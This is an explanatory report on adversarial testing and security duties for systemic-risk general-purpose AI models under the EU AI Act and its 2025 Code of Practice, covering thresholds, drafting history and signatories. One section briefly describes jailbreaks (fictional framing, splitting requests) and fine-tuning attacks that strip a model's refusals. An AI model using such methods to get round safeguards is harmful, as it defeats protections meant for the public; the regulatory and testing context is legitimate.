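# Adversarial testing and security duties for the most capable AI models under the EU AI Act

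## Which AI models does the EU law cover, and what must their developers do?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products and services that people use, and regulates them by purpose. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as medical devices or university admissions, and places few requirements on most others. A separate part, Chapter V, covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Developers of the most capable of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the large-scale risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 lists these duties in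 four short points, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the Act's regime for high-risk systems. In Chapter V it rewrote only Article 56(6), on how the European Commission assesses codes of practice. The rules for deciding which models have systemic risk, the text of Article 55 and the dates for general-purpose models remain as adopted in 2024.

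### Models, providers and the EU market

Article 3 defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products (the definition is reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page). It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

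The Act does not specify how general a model must be to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's summary, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, the usual unit of computing work) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

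Because of the language criterion, a dangerous specialist model can fall outside the Act's systemic-risk duties. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could plausibly ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, and that its developers ought to carry the Article 55 duties. But they concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, which takes in and puts out protein data rather than human language. Their legal point holds whether or not they are right about the biological risk, because a model must be general-purpose before it can be classified as posing systemic risk.

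A *provider* is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or for free, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Placing on the market* means first making the model available in the EU, so an American or Chinese company that offers its model to European customers is also a provider. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own product and offering that product. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to anything the company supplies to others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

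Companies that adapt someone else's model can also become providers. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Most adaptations use far less.

### When a model has systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the models. The impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) defines *high-impact capabilities* as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the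 most advanced models. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The word "specific" in the definition is hard to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that if it referred to whole categories of risk, the definition would exclude many of them, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. Somewhat reluctantly, they conclude that a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do. This fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It also means that a provider needs to know what earlier models could do, because the legal question is how much the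 risk has increased.

In practice, classification mostly runs through a number. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the total computing work used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Engineers usually estimate this figure, known as training compute, from the size of the model and the amount of data:

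training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

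PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the guidelines' example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. That is a little below the threshold for a general-purpose model and about 1/130 of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, needs about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token and crosses the systemic-risk threshold after roughly 4.1 trillion tokens.

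The estimate has limits. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The Act also refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, so later rounds of training add to the total. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) therefore sets out a second method, which uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked. Another of its examples is a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, using a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That works out at about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip.

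Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for those inputs, unless the model went through its data some 160 times. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it belongs to that version, the small one, which anyone can download, meets neither the compute nor the language criterion for general-purpose models.

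#### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model having high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will have them, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Notification can be due well before release because large training runs need a lot of planning. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can tell early that a model will have these capabilities, according to the legislators' reasoning on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page.

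When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. This procedure supports the view of Hacker and colleagues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, since otherwise a provider whose model has them would have no grounds to contest the classification.

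The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page, include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. A provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

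#### How many models are covered

The number of models above the threshold of 10^25 operations is growing quickly, and estimates differ in what they count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these models, does not separately count variants built on the same base model. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For late 2026, "tens of models" is a reasonable order of magnitude. There must be fewer providers than models, since the large developers each have several models above the threshold.

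The law defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model can fall out of the definition as better ones appear. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem, because the old model is still in use and as risky as before. But the compute threshold is fixed while training runs grow, so it covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026 without getting a commitment. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

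### Adversarial testing in plain terms

In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to make the model fail or help cause harm, while ordinary testing measures how well the model does what its users want. Red-teaming is the best-known form of adversarial testing. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that red-teaming in AI means stress-testing a model with simulated attacks, whereas a red team in traditional computer security tests whole systems or networks.

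The tester usually attacks the safeguards, which are the measures that limit harmful behaviour or use. The European Union's 2026 amending law lists typical safeguards in a passage about AI-made sexual images: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what these measures should prevent. For example, an attacker might present a forbidden request as part of a novel or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

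A fine-tuning attack changes the model itself. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Developers routinely do this for legitimate purposes, but an attacker can use it to remove the model's refusals. The attacker needs either a copy of the model weights (the parameters) or access to a service through which the developer lets customers fine-tune. Someone who has the weights can also run the model without the developer's filters, so protecting the weights from theft also helps prevent misuse. The attack takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, so under the Commission's one-third criterion the attacker would not become a provider of the altered model.

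Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A model may do badly on a dangerous task because it refuses, because the tester worded the task clumsily, or because it lacked a tool such as a code interpreter. A more determined user might still get it to do the task. Even if a model succeeds in only 10 percent of independent attempts, a user who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Good testers therefore try many prompts, supply tools, and often use a version of the model that does not refuse. To judge the risk, a developer needs separate tests of what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

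### The four duties in Article 55

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of freely licensed open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

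Under **point (a)**, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act names no such protocol and does not specify who would set it. It is also hard to meet both requirements, because a protocol has to stay the same for a while to become standard, whereas methods of attack keep changing. For example, a provider that ran only a fixed list of known jailbreaks would be using a standardised test but would struggle to show that it reflected the state of the art.

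The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting" adversarial testing, so a provider that tests but keeps no proper record is in breach. The testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so it concerns large-scale harm and mostly not rude or embarrassing answers. The Act sets no pass mark, such as how many attacks a model must withstand or for how long.

The timing of the tests comes from recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, and not from point (a). According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should carry out the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" the first placing on the market, with adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but are not strictly binding. The Act on its own therefore strongly suggests, but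 does not establish, that testing must come before release, and it leaves open whether outsiders must take part.

Annex XI, Section 2 requires the model's technical documentation to include, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", as quoted in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* by the law firm CMS. The description must also cover adaptations of the model, such as alignment and fine-tuning. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the documentation on request, but Article 53 gives the public no right to it.

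**Point (b)** requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level, including their sources". These risks may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use, so what customers do with the model matters as well as what the developer does. The Act leaves others to decide how much risk may remain. Recital 114 describes the work as continuous throughout the model's lifecycle and gives monitoring after release, internal accountability and cooperation with the companies that build on the model as examples.

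Under point (c) of Article 55, the provider must track and document serious incidents. It must report the relevant information, including possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

Under point (d), the provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, as Nolte and colleagues summarise it, mentions accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft. The recital does not specify which attackers the protection must stop. "Adequate" could mean protection against a lone criminal or against a state intelligence service, which require very different budgets.

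The same paper compares "adequate" with the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity that the Act requires of high-risk AI systems. The linguistic evidence that "adequate" sets a lower standard is weak. The English word could suggest a bare minimum, but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both, and recital 115 uses the two English terms together. The paper calls for technical standards to settle the level.

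High-risk systems must be robust, meaning that they keep working despite errors, faults or unusual data, but Nolte and colleagues also note that Article 55 contains no such requirement for general-purpose models. They conclude that adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack, does fall under "cybersecurity" in point (d), since recital 115 includes the circumvention of safety measures among the threats. On that view, a model that is easy to jailbreak raises a security problem as well as a risk problem under points (a) and (b). The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a recital, and the article itself does not mention jailbreaks.

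### Three ways to show compliance

Because the duties are so open, much depends on how a provider can prove that it has met them. Article 55(2) allows three routes.

A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have done this by signing the Code of July 2025. Signing does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies. Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amending law states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although Hacker and colleagues write that signing does create one.

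A *harmonised standard*, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, grants a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. None appears to exist yet for models with systemic risk, so this route seems to be closed for now. The standards work under way concerns AI systems. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies included robustness and cybersecurity specifications for systems, due by 30 April 2025, and in 2026 the legislators cited the late arrival of standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The passages on standards in the amending law also deal with high-risk systems.

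A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This keeps the Code voluntary, but a company that does not use it must show compliance from the text of Article 55 alone, without an agreed account of what "state of the art" or "adequate" requires.

### Dates of application

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. From that date the Commission could receive notifications and discuss compliance with providers, but it could not compel or punish anyone until its enforcement powers, including fines, began to apply on 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's published answers on the Act (European Commission, 2025).

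The 2026 amendments moved the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change the three dates for general-purpose models. A model first released to European customers in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one released in September 2025 had to comply from its first day. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so many of the older ones may be out of use before August 2027.

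## Where did the testing duty come from, and what legal weight does the Code of Practice have?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers agreed on the duty to test models adversarially only in December 2023, in the last days of their negotiations. They left the practical detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between October 2024 and July 2025.

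### How adversarial testing got into the Act

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Article 15 required high-risk systems to have protection, where appropriate, against "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model err. But the proposal did not require anyone to test a system by attacking it before selling it, and it placed no duties on a company that supplied only the underlying model.

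National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, were the first to address the gap. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed leaving general-purpose systems outside the Act unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose. But under the Council's common position of 6 December 2022, general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adopted rules on how to apply them. A developer could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Governments had been negotiating the passage for about a year, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council adopted its position, so the passage is unlikely to have been a response to ChatGPT, as some accounts present it.

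The European Parliament voted on its version in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Article 28b of that version set separate duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data. It required "extensive testing" during design and development, and gave evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" as an example of a suitable method. It did not mention adversarial testing or distinguish the largest models from the rest.

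Red-teaming entered the proposals that autumn, during the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The Spanish presidency proposed extra duties for a top tier of very capable models. According to press reports from October 2023, these included regular red-teaming by vetted outside testers.

In November France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for models. In a joint paper, they argued that the risk lay in the applications of AI, not in the models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two start-ups with their own models, had lobbied for a similar approach. Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding duties for the most capable models.

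The deal of 8 December 2023 combined the two positions. It gave providers in the top tier binding duties and made a code of practice one way to show compliance. Parliament's press release listed "conduct adversarial testing" as a duty separate from model evaluation, but the adopted Article 55 made it part of the evaluation and tied it to systemic risks. The adopted Act no longer required outside testers, and it kept the term "red teaming" as an example in the annex on documentation. Whether outsiders must test a model then became a central dispute in the drafting of the Code.

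### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and nine of them, three chairs and six vice-chairs, wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a technology-policy specialist at Stanford, chaired the one on governance. A recorded talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, describes the backgrounds of the nine. Samwald is a professor in Austria who works on model evaluations. Two of the vice-chairs, Alexander Zacherl and Nitarshan Rajkumar, had worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute from its early days, and Rajkumar co-founded it. The other four, Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, all research AI governance or risk. According to the European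 Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests".

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The European Commission puts the final number of participants at over 1,400, from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. An initial consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336. The Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions in total, which implies that nearly 500 came in later or by other routes.

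Participants had little time to comment on the drafts. They had two weeks for the draft of 14 November 2024, four weeks over Christmas for the draft of 19 December, and 19 days for the draft of 11 March 2025. The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

### What changed between the drafts

| Version | Adversarial testing | Outside assessment | Performance indicators |
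|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of several methods listed for "best-in-class" evaluations | A measure on assessments of risks and mitigations by independent experts | Planned, with a few samples |
| December 2024 | Providers document their testing, including adversarial testing | A commitment on external risk assessment | Preliminary examples, some of them numerical |
| March 2025 | One of several methods listed for state-of-the-art evaluations | A commitment to obtain external risk assessments before release, unless the model is safe enough | Dropped |
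| July 2025 | Still one of several listed methods, plus tests of safeguards under attack | An appendix on external model evaluations, with two exceptions | None |

The loss of the performance indicators probably matters most to a regulator, because they would have given the AI Office something concrete to check. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) planned broad measures, narrower sub-measures within them, and indicators to show whether a provider had carried them out. It also sketched an "if-then" rule. If a model turned out to have a certain dangerous capability, the provider would need certain safeguards, with indicators to guide them.

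The chairs abandoned the idea in March 2025. They wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. The final Code therefore measures a developer's testing mainly against "the state of the art", which it does not define in numbers. The developer reports what it did, and the AI Office has to judge whether that was good enough. The Code still contains a few figures, mostly for time limits and sample sizes.

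The Code's wording on adversarial testing hardly changed during drafting. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists almost the same example methods as the first draft: question sets, benchmarks, "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing", studies of how much a model helps people, simulations and a few more. Signatories cannot run only benchmarks and skip adversarial testing, though the list read alone might suggest they could, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing by name and the Code cannot waive a statutory duty. The Code also requires evaluations of how effective the safeguards are "under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples.

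Outside assessment changed much more. After the third draft came out, the Berlin think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the whole process. The assessment involved an independent review of the provider's risk management and a series of tests. Slaughter and May reported in March 2025 that technology industry bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome". The think tank argued that they were essential to protect the public and would also help European innovation.

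The final Code keeps outside testing before release but narrows it. The requirement was a separate commitment in March and is now part of an appendix. Outside evaluators assess the model but no longer have to assess the provider's wider handling of risk. The March version exempted only models that "can be deemed sufficiently safe". The final version exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It also excuses a signatory that searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any, though the signatory must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

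The list of risks also shrank, which affects what developers must test for. The first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second split the list into "systemic risks" and "additional risks for consideration", and critics objected that this made it optional to consider serious harms. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also work to identify other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but they decide for themselves whether their model poses any that are systemic.

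### Complaints about industry influence and overreach

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had privileged access to the drafting. Developers did have a separate channel. The European Audiovisual Observatory records a workshop for them on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission planned another for the week of 20 January 2025, after written comments on the second draft had closed. The drafts list "provider workshops" led by the chairs among the key features of the process.

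Part of the imbalance comes from the Act. Article 56(3) lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Providers also have to carry out the measures, so the chairs had good reason to ask them what was feasible. The published response to the charge of capture is that independent experts drafted the code and more than a thousand people could comment. Both points are true, but neither answers the objection that providers had more opportunities to talk to those experts.

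The evidence that the access changed the text is mixed. Three changes suited the developers: the indicators disappeared, outside assessment became narrower, and the security commitment's named external benchmark was replaced by a goal that each developer sets. But the final Code still requires outside testing before release for most new frontier models, which industry bodies had fought. Some of the narrowing also has a legal explanation. The Code only helps providers meet the Act's duties, and recital 114 accepts internal testers, so it is hard for the Code to require outside ones.

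The chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, without specifying either, and called the resulting framework the best of its kind in the world. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, which helps explain why the measures are demanding.

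Other critics objected that the drafts narrowed the law. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that a code could not make it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code partly addresses their objection by requiring signatories to at least consider those risks, but it does not restore discrimination to the list of risks that all signatories must examine.

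Meta made the opposite complaint. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and does not add to or extend the Act's duties.

The Commission is formally right, because no company has to sign the Code, but Meta has a point in substance about some measures. The Code requires a provider to define tiers of risk, write a standing Framework and have outsiders test the model. Article 55 does not require the first two, and the Act leaves open whether the third is mandatory. The Commission can answer that Article 55 obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that the Code describes one serious way to do so. That answer works if the Commission accepts other serious ways, so the dispute depends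 on how it treats companies that do not sign.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. The large American developers among them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed binding rules in 2023, also signed. The others were AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

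The list of signatories is shorter than it was at the start. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 signatories in August 2025. Accexible, one of the companies that have since left, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's page gives no reasons for the departures. No leading developer appears to have left.

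The number of signatories is a poor guide to how widely the safety chapter applies. LINAGORA and Pleias, for example, are known for small language models far below the systemic-risk threshold. Such companies may choose to apply the chapter, but the Act does not require them to meet the duties behind it. The signatures that matter here are those of the few frontier model developers, and most of the Western developers have signed.

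xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It announced this on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began to apply. TechInformed reports that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Its public statement directed that word at the copyright provisions and supported the part on safety. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but for adversarial testing it is in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

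Meta has refused to sign any part of the Code. Besides Kaplan's legal objections, the company argued that signing would hold back innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". The refusal matters because Meta has built models above the threshold. It trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as a model of that size needs to cross the threshold.

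No well-known Chinese developer has signed the Code. TechInformed found no China-based company on the original list of signatories, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot were absent from the list in September 2026. Their legal duties are the same whether or not they sign, but they have not promised to meet them in the way the Code describes.

The American government had a different objection to the Code, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta's refusal is evidence that companies were not strictly forced to sign, although those that don't sign have more to explain.

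### Does signing create a presumption of conformity?

In EU product law, a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If a product follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show it does not. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, contrary to what Hacker and colleagues write.

The clearest evidence is the wording of Article 55(2). Providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, whereas complying with such a standard gives them the "presumption of conformity". The legislators used the two expressions side by side, so it is hard to read them as meaning the same thing. The recital on codes of practice in the 2026 amending law removed any doubt. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reads the Code the same way.

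The Code's disclaimer, which critics of the presumption theory also often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and all three drafts contain nearly the same sentence. But an opponent can usually rebut a presumption of conformity, so the disclaimer would be true even if adherence created one. The case against a presumption has to rest on Article 55(2) and the amending law.

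The Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, but this did not create a presumption of conformity. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Code as non-binding. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also assessed the Code and found it adequate. The Commission chose to issue an opinion even though the Act, as adopted in 2024, gave it the stronger option of approving a code through an implementing act, which would have given the Code "general validity" throughout the EU.

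If a signatory tests its model as the Code prescribes and releases it, and outsiders then find a simple jailbreak that unlocks help with a biological weapon, the company can point to its adherence as evidence that it met Article 55. The Commission may still conclude that the testing did not reflect the state of the art, and it would not have to overturn a legal presumption to do so. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to fault a company that had faithfully followed a text the Commission itself had called adequate. A dispute is more likely over whether the company did follow the Code, because phrases such as "sufficiently robust" leave room for disagreement.

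### What signing buys, and what others must show

The advantages of signing are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code will focus on whether they do what it requires. These companies can also expect more trust. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) describes the benefit as "legal certainty", which is fair in the sense that signatories know which tasks are expected of them, but signing does not give them immunity. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently, which gives them a continuing say in how the Commission interprets the Code's open-ended phrases.

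Bertuzzi reported that lighter scrutiny and smaller fines were expected. The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in the Act, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine.

Another advantage of signing, now expired, was the Commission's promise to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything in the first year as acting in good faith. The FAQ says the AI Office "will not necessarily" regard them as having broken their commitments. The longer Q&A says that it will not, and adds that it will not reproach them for violating the Act. The difference has mattered little since the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply.

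A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". According to the FAQ, the Commission expects the provider to report the measures it has taken and explain how they fulfil the Act's duties, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

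For adversarial testing, this might mean that Meta describes its own red-teaming, explains why it tests for certain risks, and justifies each point at which it does less than the Code requires. The gap analysis is only an example, and a company could instead argue directly from Article 55. But if the AI Office routinely asks for such a comparison, even companies that rejected the Code will be judged against it. Meta's complaint about overreach would then have more merit than the Commission's formal answer suggests.

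The Code can also become outdated. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, but an update binds existing signatories only if they sign it. The chairs had asked for a mechanism to make changes effective immediately in rare emergencies, but the Commission's published account of the update process does not include one. Until the text changes, the AI Office can issue guidance on how to apply it. The Code also refers repeatedly to the "state of the art", so signatories have to improve their testing as attack methods improve.

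## What adversarial testing does the Code require before a release?

The Code makes adversarial testing part of a risk process that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, works out how each could lead to harm, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is, the release can go ahead. Otherwise the signatory must add safeguards or restrict the release, and then repeat the steps.

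Suppose a company called Norland has signed the Code and wants to release a large language model through its own chatbot and a paid online service. Without safeguards, the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so Norland relies on an input filter, a smaller model that reads each prompt and blocks the dangerous ones.

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the company deployed the model under the "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical risks in its own framework, with several layers of safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers that monitor use in real time and measures against individual accounts.

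### Setting the limits in advance

The process starts with the Framework, the signatory company's standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The Framework must set out the company's systemic risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each one. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The Code requires the company to approve the Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

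Tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though a signatory can add other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached, so a signatory whose model has reached every tier in its Framework has to define a higher one. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks they all have to assess, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers aren't suitable.

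The research organisation METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. One tier covers any model that can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would need strong protection against theft before building such a model, and would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking capabilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough for this tier.

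A model reaches the biological tier of Norland's Framework by correctly answering 60 percent of a private set of 200 questions about laboratory problems, which is the median score of trained virologists. Norland will release such a model only with safeguards that keep ordinary users from getting its help with these problems.

Each signatory chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk it will accept. It can later update its Framework, and the Code does not prohibit it from raising a threshold, though it would have to justify the new tier and record the change in a log that the AI Office can read. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore a little optimistic when it argues that setting the criteria beforehand at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

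The Framework also needs to include only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, which allows vague promises. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends tying each capability threshold to a named response.

### Lighter tests during development

While a model is in development, the signatory must run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its Framework. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for the full evaluation before release. METR suggests testing each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) doubles, after each phase of later training, and before new teams get access or the model gets new tools. On that schedule, a training run whose effective compute grows tenfold would pass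 three compute-based trigger points.

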